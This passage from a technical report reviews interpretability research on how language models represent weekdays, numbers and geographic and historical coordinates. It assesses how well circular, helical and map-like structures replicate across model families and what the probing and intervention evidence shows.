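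The difference in layer explains most of the disagreement. After layer 28, the model does little except turn the activation into scores for the next token. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday gives both days similar scores, and the probability shifts smoothly as the point moves. After layer 2, many layers remain, and they can move a point near Monday back towards Monday. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment on the prompts of Wurgaft and colleagues, the probability changed in steps at layer 2 and smoothly at layer 28.

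That comparison changes the token as well as the layer. This is largely unavoidable, because steering the weekday token no longer works by layer 22, and at layer 2 the end of the prompt contains no answer to steer. Both experiments can be right, because the early ring represents the day named in the question, while the late ring represents the day the model is about to output. The smooth result shows that a late activation can lead the model to divide probability between neighbouring days. That is useful for controlling an answer, but it isn't evidence that the model has a concept of a time between Monday and Tuesday.

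### What lies between two days

Some earlier evidence supported such a concept. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues tested the idea in Llama 3.1 8B with sentences that combined clock times with days.

The clock time shifted the day's position on the ring by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. If the gap between two days represented 24 hours, a time 12 hours from midday should shift the position by about 26°. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts similar in size to those from clock times. 99.8% of the variation between clock times lay outside the plane of the ring.

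They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway to the next or previous day. If the ring were a continuous dial, this would change the time by 12 hours. The predicted hour moved by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push along a direction outside the ring that tracks early and late moved it by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 the other. This is strong evidence against the ring encoding the time of day, at least in Llama. They didn't repeat the test in Mistral, where the original shift appeared.

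Perhaps the gaps represent doubt about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues tried sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became more equally likely, the activation stayed near one day's spoke and moved towards the centre of the ring rather than around it. For adjacent days, the two groups of points were too close to separate cleanly, so the evidence comes mainly from days two or three apart.

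Finally, they took 32,799 web passages that end in the name of a day. Points for the same day scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. They then replaced the day in each passage with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 and the points formed seven clusters. So the preceding text mostly shifts the whole ring without rotating it.

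Every passage in this test ended in one of the seven weekday names, so the test was unlikely to find anything in the gaps between them except an effect of context. It left out words such as "weekend", which Engels and colleagues had found between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral. Their finding suggests that the gaps are not completely empty, though an eighth cluster for "weekend" would still not make the ring continuous. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that weekdays are a discrete concept, so a ring of colours might behave differently.

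### Date arithmetic without the circle

Engels and colleagues suspected that models add days by rotating around the circle of weekdays, as in the Clock or Pizza algorithms. In a late layer of Mistral, layer 25, they found a circle for the answer after subtracting the separate effects of the starting day and the number of days added. Adding seven days on a circle is a full turn back to the starting day, but Mistral got all seven questions about "seven days from" a given day wrong.

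The evidence from Llama 3.1 8B is much stronger, and it points to ordinary addition. Feucht and colleagues tested additions of up to two years. The model was always right when the count stayed within the calendar year, but its accuracy fell to 55% when the count ran past December. A model that added on a circle would treat the step from December to January like any other. The questions that run past December also involve larger numbers, which may account for part of the drop.

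To find where the addition happens, they searched each layer for a small subspace that holds the starting month. Swapping that subspace between prompts at the last token, just before the layer 18 MLP, changed the answer as predicted more than 95% of the time. Just after the MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, because the model had already combined the month with the number to be added. This fits the earlier interventions in Llama 3 8B and Mistral, which lost their effect as the day moved to the last token at layers 15 to 17.

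A circular probe could not reliably find the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. This alone proves little, because the probe looked only at the first five principal components, and in Mistral the answer's circle did not show up in those components until the team removed the effects of the inputs. A patching experiment is more convincing. When Feucht and colleagues copied the layer 18 result from a question about months into a plain addition prompt, the model produced the sum without subtracting 12, such as 14 for six months after August. It also gave different numbers for sums of 9 and 21, although both mean September and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months.

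Even when the model named the wrong month, the copied activation often contained the right total. For questions such as twenty months after October, where the total is 30, the activation gave the correct sum in 63% of interventions. The model can add the months but has trouble converting the total back into a month.

Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, perform most of this computation, and almost all the neurons that matter for weekdays, months and hours also matter for ordinary addition. Feucht and colleagues caution that they studied only one model. Mistral could still solve these tasks by rotating the circle, and nobody has run the same patching test on it.

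### How far the ring has replicated

The table sorts these results by the levels of sameness from earlier in the report.

| Study | Models | Layer and token | Prompt | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B | 7 and 8, weekday token | Ordinary text | Order |
| Engels and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Early layers, weekday token | "Two days from Monday is" | Causal use, to identify the starting day |
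| Tiblias and colleagues | Llama, Qwen and Gemma, 2B to 70B | Best layer, end of prompt | Which of three people acted first | Linear readability, for dates |
| David and Fomin | Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Three-quarters of the way through, weekday token | No imposed order | Order, roughly |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 28, end of prompt | "What day is four days after Monday?" | Order; causal use, to choose the answer |
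| Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Most layers, weekday or month token | "What month is six months after August?" | Linear readability, but addition without the circle |
| Gupta and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-2 XL | 2, weekday token | "On Monday, she missed her train." | Order, with steps between days |

Calendar order is by far the best replicated property of these circles. It appears in models from five developers, and at the weekday token it doesn't depend much on the prompt. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain it, though the order may come from the statistics of the training text, which are similar for all these models. There is little evidence that distances and topology also match, because none of these studies compared the 21 pairwise distances between days across models or ran persistent homology on the ordinary weekday ring.

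A team that moves a weekday tool to a new model can reasonably expect to find the days in order around a circle. It shouldn't assume that a point between two days represents anything meaningful, or that moving a day's representation around the circle will shift the result of a calculation as it would on a clock face. The team needs to test both assumptions by intervening in the new model, at the layer and token where the tool will work.

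None of the six studies compared training seeds. Each released model is a single training run, and both sides of the steering dispute rely on the same one, Llama 3.1 8B, as does the arithmetic result. The models from different developers started from different weights, so the order can't depend on one particular initialization. But we don't know how often a given training recipe produces the ring, or whether a retrained Llama would still add months in base 10. Experiments on the small PolyPythias models could show how often the ring appears, using fairly little compute. They probably can't show whether the arithmetic method recurs, since models of that size may fail at the task, as GPT-2 does.

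## Number helices and periodic number features across models

Numbers allow a stricter test than weekdays. Some tokenizers have a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, which gives analysts enough points to fit a shape to some numbers and test it on others. The weekday studies examined only finished models, but researchers studying numbers have also trained models from scratch, altering the training text and varying the design and tokenizer to find out what produces the shape.

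### The helix in three models

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the activation for a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right].$$

The matrix $C$ sets the direction in activation space for each entry of $B(a)$. The first entry is the straight line for size, and each cosine and sine pair is a circle. On the circle with period 10, the number 37 sits at 252°, together with 7, 17 and every other number that ends in 7. The circle with period 2 only separates odd numbers from even ones. (Its sine is zero at every whole number, so only eight of the nine entries do any work.)

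The team chose the periods partly from the data and partly by assumption. GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360 had strong waves of period 2, 5 and 10. The wave of period 2 disappeared from the analysis when the team added 361, perhaps because a list of odd length has no frequency of exactly one half. They chose a period of 100 because that wave was strong and because we write numbers in base 10.

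They tested the helix on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums correctly. To judge the fit, they replaced the activation at the first number with the helix's value for a different number while the model worked on a sum, and measured how much this raised the score of the answer the new number would give. The table shows the effect at the best layer of GPT-J.

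| Replacement | Rise in the answer's score |
|---|---|
| The real activation for the new number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial of degree nine | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86% of the full effect, and the circles accounted for nearly all of that. It still beat the principal components when fitted on 80% of the numbers and tested on the rest. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to work with arbitrary labels. Removing the helix's directions from the activation did about as much damage as removing the whole activation. The patching results were similar in Pythia and Llama.

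This is strong evidence that all three models have the circles and use them for addition. But the helix doesn't fully describe numbers, even in GPT-J. It did worse than the principal components when the model had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve $x - a = 0$. The evidence that the models share a method of addition is weaker. A helix for the answer fitted the last token less well in Llama than in the other two models, and the team could not find where any of the models multiplies sines and cosines, which the Clock algorithm requires.

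Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, examined the same three models' activations at the equals sign of two-digit additions and multiplications. They compared six candidate shapes with a smooth curve that has no periodic part. A torus or a "ribbon" (a helix whose radius changes with the number) won all 338 comparisons that had a clear winner. This supports the helix, but only against the other shapes tested.

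They also asked whether each shape represents the quantity it seems to, or is a by-product of how the model represents a related one. In 23 × 17, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a circle for that digit could come from how the model represents 21. After removing related quantities from the activations, they classed 81% of 1,330 shapes as inherited in this way. That figure is probably too high, because a shape counted as inherited unless the evidence for it rose after the removal, even if the evidence fell only slightly. Changing an inherited shape also affected the answer about as often as changing one of the others.

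### Sine waves in more families

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found strong waves of period 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the token vectors of GPT-2 XL, with similar patterns in other models. (At whole numbers, a wave of period 2.5 repeats every five numbers, as does a wave of period 5.) *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) fitted a separate circular probe to each digit. In the best layer of Mistral 7B, the probes decoded every number in the validation set correctly. In Llama 3 8B, probes fitted on numerals also decoded spelled-out numbers such as "twenty-two", with up to 68.6% accuracy.

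The broadest test of hidden layers comes from Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*. They studied six models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families, using numbers in recipes, medical codes, legal dates and mathematical problems. Their probe maps an activation $x$ to a set of features $z = Wx$ and gives each candidate number $v$ from 0 to 999 the score

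$$\sum_j a_j \sin(\phi_j + f_j v)\, z_j,$$

where the strengths $a_j$, offsets $\phi_j$ and frequencies $f_j$ are learned. The candidate with the highest score is the probe's answer. They tested the probe on numbers missing from its training set, so it had to extend the waves to new values. Its accuracy was above 80% in all but two cases and above 90% in most, while guessing would give 0.1%. Nearly all the weak results came from the first and last layers.

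This is good evidence that the waves recur across families, but it doesn't fully support the claim that they are "almost perfectly universal". Štefánik and colleagues ranked the frequencies in the token vectors of eight models by strength and found that the top 63 were the same in all of them. They chose 63 because it was the largest number for which agreement was perfect, so the result shows how far the agreement extends but doesn't test a prediction that could have failed.

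They also left out models above 30 billion parameters because of hardware limits, and the one model known to lack a regular wave pattern, OLMo 2 32B, is just over that size. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, had examined token vectors in models from 1 to 72 billion parameters and found only this exception. Its sine-based probe did badly on OLMo 2 32B, yet the model made errors on only 0.05% of additions, the lowest rate of the four OLMo 2 models tested. The pattern therefore did not recur in every model of the family, and its absence did not visibly harm addition. The model may still build the waves in later layers, which Kadlčík and colleagues did not check.

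The choice of measure can also hide periodic features. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) compares the distances between numbers and finds that the logarithm of the numbers' size explains 55% to 63% of the variation. Its plan included a search for periodic patterns only if simple curves based on size had an $R^2$ below 0.20. Their $R^2$ always exceeded 0.68, so the search never took place. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) reports an average Procrustes mismatch of about 0.01, but even a match that close could miss a small circle.

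### Spikes and readable remainders

Fu and colleagues provide the best evidence on what recurs and why, because they trained their own models under controlled conditions. They worked with the token vectors $e(n)$ for the numbers $n = 0$ to $N-1$, with $N = 1{,}000$ for the Llama 3 tokenizer. The discrete Fourier transform of these vectors is

$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n} e^{-2\pi i n\nu}\,e(n),$$

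where $\nu$ is a whole number divided by $N$. The transform multiplies the list of vectors by a wave of frequency $\nu$ and adds up the results. If part of each vector repeats every ten numbers, that part stays in step with the wave at $\nu = 1/10$ and the sum is large. Parts that vary in other ways mostly cancel. A spike at period $T$ is a frequency $1/T$ at which the power $\|F_\nu\|^2$ is clearly higher than at its neighbours.

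They call it **spectral convergence** when different systems have spikes at the same periods, here 2, 5 and 10. **Geometric convergence** is the stronger result that a linear probe can read the remainder of $n$ after division by $T$ from the vectors. For $T = 10$ the remainder is the last digit. They score the probe by

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T},$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe, and which they report as a percentage.

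Spikes appear in every model tested, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, state-space models such as Mamba, a modern LSTM variant, and the static word embeddings GloVe and FastText. They also appear in a plain list of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

Readable remainders were much less common. The team trained three networks on the same 10 billion tokens of web text and compared them with the raw counts. One was a Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that keeps a running summary of the text instead of using ordinary attention.

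| System | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 | κ, odd or even | κ, last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | Yes | Chance | Chance |
| Raw token counts | Yes | Chance | Chance |

For the last digit, a κ of 85 means the probe was right 87% of the time, and a κ of 78 means it was right 80% of the time. A study that scored only the spikes would report one universal representation of numbers across all four rows, even though the fourth row isn't a representation.

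Each κ is an average over 30 fits of the probe (three seeds and ten ways of splitting the numbers), not over retrained networks.

The stronger property has replicated well among released models. In eight models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, κ was at least 98 for periods 2, 5 and 10. The models differed on other remainders. For division by 3, κ was at chance in GPT-2, 34 in Llama 3.2 1B and 99.8 in Llama 3 8B. For division by 7, only DeepSeek-V3 did well, at 84. A team that moves a last-digit probe to another of these models can expect to find the digit there, but a tool that depends on remainders after division by 3 might not work. OLMo 2 32B was not among the eight, so it isn't known whether a linear probe can read the last digit from its irregular vectors.

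### Why a spike is necessary but not sufficient

Fu and colleagues prove that remainders can't be readable without a spike, but that a spike doesn't make them readable. Take the numbers 0 to 999 and group them by last digit, which gives ten groups of 100. Let $\mu_r$ be the average vector of the group with last digit $r$. A wave of period 10 has the same value at 7, 17, 27 and so on, so at this period the transform depends only on the group averages:

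$$F_{\ell/10} = \frac{100}{\sqrt{1000}}\sum_{r=0}^{9}\mu_r\,e^{-2\pi i \ell r/10}, \qquad \ell = 1,\dots,9.$$

The frequencies with $\ell$ above 1 belong to shorter waves that also repeat every ten numbers. If all ten averages are equal, the terms in each sum cancel and all nine sums are zero. The sums are all zero only in this case.

If there is no power at any of these frequencies, the averages are equal. No linear rule can then completely separate numbers ending in 3 from numbers ending in 7, because a boundary that did so would also put their averages on opposite sides. Logistic regression, the linear probe that the team used, learns nothing from equally large groups with equal averages. A linear probe can therefore read the last digit only if there is some power at these frequencies.

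To show that this power is not enough, the team constructed an example in which each number has a single coordinate instead of a vector:

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm,$$

where $r$ is the last digit and $m$ is the number formed by the digits before it. For 427, $r$ is 7 and $m$ is 42. Set $A = 5$. In every group $m$ runs from 0 to 99 and averages 49.5, so the group averages are $5r + 49.5B$. They are always 5 apart, whatever the value of $B$. The total power at period 10 and its shorter waves is $N$ times the variance of these averages, or 1,000 × 25 × 8.25 = 206,250, and $B$ has no effect on it.

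But whether a linear probe can read the digit depends on $B$. With $B = 0.03$, the numbers ending in 2 lie between 10 and 12.97, and those ending in 3 lie between 15 and 17.97, so nine thresholds along the line separate all ten groups.

With $B = 31$, the numbers ending in 2 lie at 10, 41, 72 and so on, and those ending in 3 lie at 15, 46, 77 and so on. The groups are now mixed together along the whole line. A linear classifier can only cut the line into ten stretches, one for each answer. Numbers with the same last digit are 31 apart, so a stretch of length $L$ contains at most $L/31 + 1$ of them. The whole line is 3,114 long, so the number of correct answers is at most

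$$\frac{3{,}114}{31} + 10 \approx 110$$

out of 1,000. The best possible accuracy is therefore about 11%, when guessing gives 10%.

This example is less striking than it seems, because the large steady drift also adds power at the frequencies next to the spike. The spike's height stays the same, but with $B = 31$ it is only about 2.6 times as high as its surroundings. The conclusion doesn't depend on this, because a single slow, large wave across all 1,000 numbers would mix the groups almost as thoroughly without adding any power near the spike.

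Real token vectors have many dimensions, and a probe can use the direction that best separates the groups. How well it separates them depends on the ratio of the distance between group averages to the spread within each group along that direction. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the Transformer, but its best ratio was about a hundredth of the Transformer's. Within each group, the LSTM's vectors varied most along the directions that carried the periodic signal.

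A remainder can also be hard to read linearly even when the representation contains the information. In the Transformer, κ was 85 for the last digit but only 64 for the remainder after division by 5, although the last digit determines that remainder. A linear probe for the remainder must give numbers ending in 3 and 8 the same answer with one formula, which is difficult if the two groups lie far apart.

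### What makes remainders readable

Fu and colleagues trained the same Transformer on altered versions of the text to find out which features of the text matter. Some versions limited how many number tokens could influence one another. Others cut the text into short windows or replaced the numbers.

| Change to the training text | κ, last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77 |
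| Windows of 64 tokens | 72 |
| At most two numbers can interact | 53 |
| Windows of eight tokens | 52 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45 |
| Windows of two tokens | 41 |
| Numbers taken from other documents, in their original sequence | 29 |
| Every number drawn at random, with the usual frequencies | Chance |

The spikes were nearly the same in every version. The last version preserves only how often each number appears, so a number's position in the text carries no information about its value. Frequency alone is therefore enough to produce the spikes, as the raw counts had suggested.

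Readable remainders depend on both the words around each number and the interactions between numbers. Taking the numbers from other documents, which keeps their sequence but breaks their link to the surrounding words, lowers κ from 85 to 29. Keeping the words but preventing numbers from interacting lowers it to 45. Word2vec vectors trained on the same text reached 29, so simple co-occurrence accounts for part of the structure but not most of it.

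The network's design also matters. Cutting the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised κ from chance to 85 for whether a number is odd or even and to 39 for its last digit. So recurrence itself didn't cause the LSTM's chance-level results. This is consistent with the good results of Gated DeltaNet, which is also recurrent.

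Changing the optimiser had smaller effects. With Muon, a newer optimiser, κ for the last digit was 85 in the Transformer and 78 in Gated DeltaNet, compared with 72 and 70 with the standard AdamW. In Mamba-2, κ was lower with Muon (77) than with AdamW (80), but this three-point gap could easily be due to the random seed, which can't be checked without retrained copies.

The team also tracked the Transformer through pretraining. Probe accuracy and the power at periods 2, 5 and 10 rose smoothly together.

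Readable remainders seem to help with arithmetic, but the evidence is indirect. When the team fine-tuned two of the Transformers on long additions, the one pretrained on the original text learned much faster than the one pretrained on random numbers. But the second model's training data never used numbers meaningfully, so the model lacked much more than readable remainders.

In a cleaner test, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 small from scratch on sums in which every number was a single token, and it reached only 54% accuracy on new sums. When they gave the untrained network the pretrained model's token vectors, kept those fixed, and trained the rest, it reached 100% with all five seeds. This shows that the pretrained vectors are very useful for addition, but not that the waves are responsible, because the vectors also encode each number's size and much else.

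### Learning from sums alone

Fu and colleagues also trained Transformers only on addition, with two seeds for each optimiser. When the numbers had up to nine digits and the tokenizer split them into groups of three, all the runs developed spikes at the expected periods, and probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfect. When every number and every answer fitted into one token, the spikes varied from run to run and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, only one of the two runs eventually learned to add pairs it had not seen.

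The tokenizer changes the problem the network has to solve. To add 412,650 and 103,500 in groups of three digits, the network must compute 650 + 500 as 150 with 1 to carry, then 412 + 103 + 1 as 516. Each output token is a sum modulo 1,000. A circular representation suits this task, and periods of 2, 5 and 10 divide 1,000 evenly. Single-token sums never reach 1,000, so no period has an advantage over another.

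Two further experiments support this explanation. On six-digit sums, the network learned the usual spikes and remainders with a tokenizer that splits numbers into groups of three digits, but not with one that gives most numbers a single token. When the team wrote the numbers in base 15, the readable remainders were those for 3, 5 and 15, but in base 16 the network learned none of them. The team attributes this to 10 and 15 each being a product of two different primes, which lets a network split the problem into smaller ones, while 16 is a power of 2. This can't be the full explanation, because networks trained on addition modulo a prime also learn circles, and a prime can't be split.

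The single-token result agrees with an earlier one from Zhou and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 XL from scratch on single-token sums. They found no spikes at the usual periods, although the model answered 94% of new sums correctly. Together with the OLMo 2 32B result, this suggests that a model can add fairly well without the usual periodic features in its token vectors. The pretrained version of GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned on the same task, reached 99.7%. Most of the scratch-trained model's errors were off by one, as we would expect if it could estimate the size of the answer but not determine the last digit.

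Some tokenizers give every digit its own token, so no single token stands for 37 and the original claim has to change. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied one such model, Qwen3-4B, as it added three ten-digit numbers. In the final layer, the activations formed ten clusters, one for each possible next digit, and each cluster was subdivided by the carry from the column to the right. Wrong answers tended to fall between neighbouring clusters. Clusters by digit are almost inevitable in a final layer, where the model is about to output a digit, so this finding is not evidence for or against the helix in earlier layers.

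A fairer comparison would look at the last token of each number, where the model can combine information from all the number's tokens. Štefánik and colleagues found that this can work, since their probe recovered the second-to-last token with 99% accuracy from the last token's activation in a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens, and the probe recovered almost nothing about a token five positions back. In a model with one token per digit, a helix that represents the entire number might therefore be visible only for fairly short numbers.

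## World maps and timelines across models

PCA can show the weekday ring without any information about the calendar, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark found their world map by fitting a linear probe to the true coordinates of thousands of places. Researchers looking for the map in another model fit a new probe to the same coordinates. Such maps have appeared in nearly every model tested, but also in word vectors that no language model produced, so it is hard to say what their recurrence shows.

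### The original maps and their replications

Gurnee and Tegmark collected 186,669 names in six datasets. Three contain places (worldwide, in the United States and in New York City). The others contain historical figures with their years of death, artworks with their release dates, and dated newspaper headlines. They ran the names through three Llama-2 models and six Pythia models, and fitted a probe for each layer to the activations at each name's last token.

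For world places held out of the fit, $R^2$ was 0.88 in Llama-2 7B and 0.91 in Llama-2 70B. It was 0.79 and 0.84 for year of death, but only 0.22 and 0.36 for places in New York City. Pythia scored clearly lower, perhaps because it was trained on 300 billion tokens rather than 2 trillion. Nonlinear probes scored barely higher than linear ones. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made little difference to the scores, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them.

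Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, repeated the world experiment on many more families, including GPT-2, OPT, GPT-Neo and several models related to BERT. Even tiny models gave a recognisable map, and $R^2$ rose with model size. Errors tended to be smaller for countries whose names appear more often in the Pile, but did not correlate with a place's population.

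Larger models also have wider activations, which give a probe more features to use. Godey and colleagues tried to rule out an effect of width by joining each activation to a copy of itself, but a copy gives a linear probe no new information, so the check would almost certainly have found no effect even if width mattered. Barenholtz ran a better check by reducing every activation to 300 principal components. Scores on coordinates fell by at most about 0.02 for both Llama-2 7B and Pythia-2.8B, so width explains little of their success.

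Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used far less supervision. They studied commercial models that turn a text into a single vector, and built each axis by subtracting the vectors of places at one extreme from those at the other. With only two pairs of places, positions along the axes correlated at 0.80 with latitude and 0.94 with longitude in a Google model. The places were mostly famous ones, which should be the easiest to locate.

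They also suggest that the vectors may represent longitude as a loop, because cities between Tokyo and Manhattan fell in the right order across the date line. But they divided the globe into three stretches and ordered the cities in each separately, and three axes can each order their cities correctly without forming a circle.

### What the probe contributes

The probe's projection is fitted to the true coordinates, with thousands of adjustable weights for each one, whereas PCA doesn't use them. In Gurnee and Tegmark's data, the first few principal components mostly separated types of entity, so a plain PCA plot wouldn't have shown the map.

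The probe trains on about 32,000 places and predicts the locations of thousands of others, so overfitting is not the main worry that it was with seven weekdays. But as Gurnee and Tegmark warned, the probe can still produce a map using only information about which country each place is in.

Suppose there are three countries with three towns each. The towns' latitudes are 58, 60 and 62 in the first country, 38, 40 and 42 in the second, and 18, 20 and 22 in the third. The model represents only the country, so the best a probe can do is to predict 60, 40 or 20 for every town in it. The squared errors add up to 24. Guessing the overall average of 40 every time would give 2,424, so

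$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{24}{2{,}424} \approx 0.99.$$

The probe predicts the same latitude for all three towns in a country, so it doesn't capture any differences in latitude within countries. A probe that reversed the order of the towns in every country, for example by predicting a latitude of 62 for the town at 58, would still score 0.96.

The real data show much the same pattern. Barenholtz predicted each place's position from its country's average position and got an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for any of the language models.

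Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether their probes only added up country labels by refitting them with one country left out at a time. A probe that only added up labels would have no way to locate the missing country. They measured error as the share of places whose predictions landed closer to a target's true location than the target's own prediction did, so guessing gives 0.5. In Llama-2 70B, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16, still far better than chance. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They called this weak evidence for a map, since the model could also have labels for larger regions that include the missing country. For New York's boroughs, the error rose from 0.26 to 0.43, which leaves little sign of a city map.

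### The same map from word vectors

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard had already found in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) that small language models predicted city coordinates no better than word2vec. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that the earlier work covered few cities and small models, but they didn't test static embeddings on their own data. Barenholtz tested them on the world places and historical figures, using the same kind of probe and the same training-test split, and represented each name as the average of its words' vectors.

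These averages reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Eastern place names lie closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and western ones lie closer to the names of American universities. Both kinds of word tend to appear in texts about particular parts of the world, so similarity to them may help predict longitude even though neither refers to it directly.

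Averaging doesn't distinguish between places that share a name, such as the various Springfields, so Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec. It gives each Wikipedia article a fixed vector learned from the words around links to it and from the articles it is linked with. The table covers only the places and people that have such a vector.

| Representation | $R^2$, latitude and longitude | Median error | Correlation within countries, latitude | $R^2$, year of death |
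|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61, 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 | 0.82 |

Barenholtz concludes that the article vectors match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2 7B on year of death. Their $R^2$ scores do match, but the vectors' median error for places is twice Pythia's. $R^2$ depends heavily on the largest errors, so Pythia probably locates most places more accurately but gets a few very wrong. The comparison also favours the article vectors, which start from the correct identity of each place and come from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Barenholtz acknowledges both points and convincingly presents the result as an existence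 proof that fixed associations can support most of the probe's performance.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) predicted the same targets surprisingly well with an even simpler baseline that used only counts of two- to four-letter sequences in each name.

| Dataset | Spelling alone | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
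| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Artworks | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Gurnee and Tegmark suggested, based on the 70B model's better score on New York, that very large models might form maps of individual cities. Predicting locations from the spelling of the place names works about as well, because many of the names contain a borough or a street number. On the other datasets, Llama-2 clearly does better than spelling, and Garg concludes that the world map contains more than can be inferred from the names.

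Spelling also predicts the locations of world places as well as the averaged word vectors do, which complicates Barenholtz's argument. Those vectors may partly reflect the language of a name, or the state or province that about a quarter of the names include, rather than information in the corpus about the place. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Garg could choose a nonlinear predictor. The article vectors are better evidence for the role of text statistics, since they do much better than spelling. The next section covers how word statistics come to have a map-like layout.

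### Order within countries and centuries

Most of Llama-2's advantage over word vectors comes from identifying the right country. Within countries, its predicted latitudes correlated with the true ones at only about 0.35. When Barenholtz replaced each prediction with the average prediction for that place's country, Llama-2's $R^2$ for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93, so the within-country detail in its predictions lowered the score overall.

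But another of Barenholtz's experiments suggests that this understates what the model represents. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear formula could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. Its overall $R^2$ was almost zero, as expected, but its correlation within countries was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe had mostly fitted the differences between countries, which account for nearly all the error. So Llama-2 contains a fair amount of information about where places lie within a country, and a probe for the whole world is a poor way to find it. Removing the part that GloVe shares lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, so most of the correlation remained. A fair comparison would also refit the probe to article vectors with the country removed.

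For dates, the within-group test is less informative. No representation ordered people well within a century, with correlations of at most 0.14, but a model that puts people in the right century already has a coarse timeline. Llama-2's median error was about 95 years on the full test set, so it could hardly order people who died in the same century. The high $R^2$ for dates is not very impressive, because knowing only whether someone died before 500, between 500 and 1400, or later gives an $R^2$ of 0.80.

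Barenholtz also held out entire continents, and every representation did worse than guessing the average of the held-out coordinates. Llama-2's $R^2$ was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and GloVe's was −0.52 and −0.89. With the Americas held out, Llama-2's median error in longitude was about 150°. The test is harsh because hardly any places at those longitudes remain in the training data. Still, if one direction in the activations tracked longitude all the way around the world, and the probe had found it, the probe should have predicted the held-out longitudes well. Gurnee and Tegmark's held-out countries were easier because their neighbours stayed in the training data.

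The language models did better than the static vectors on missing periods of history. Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below zero. The advantage is small, but it reflects generalisation rather than sorting into familiar groups. Feuerstein and colleagues found a similar limit in news articles from 2020 to 2025. Their time axis ordered days between its seed dates well but failed on days outside that range. They suggest that the axis follows changes in news topics rather than time itself.

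### Larger and newer models

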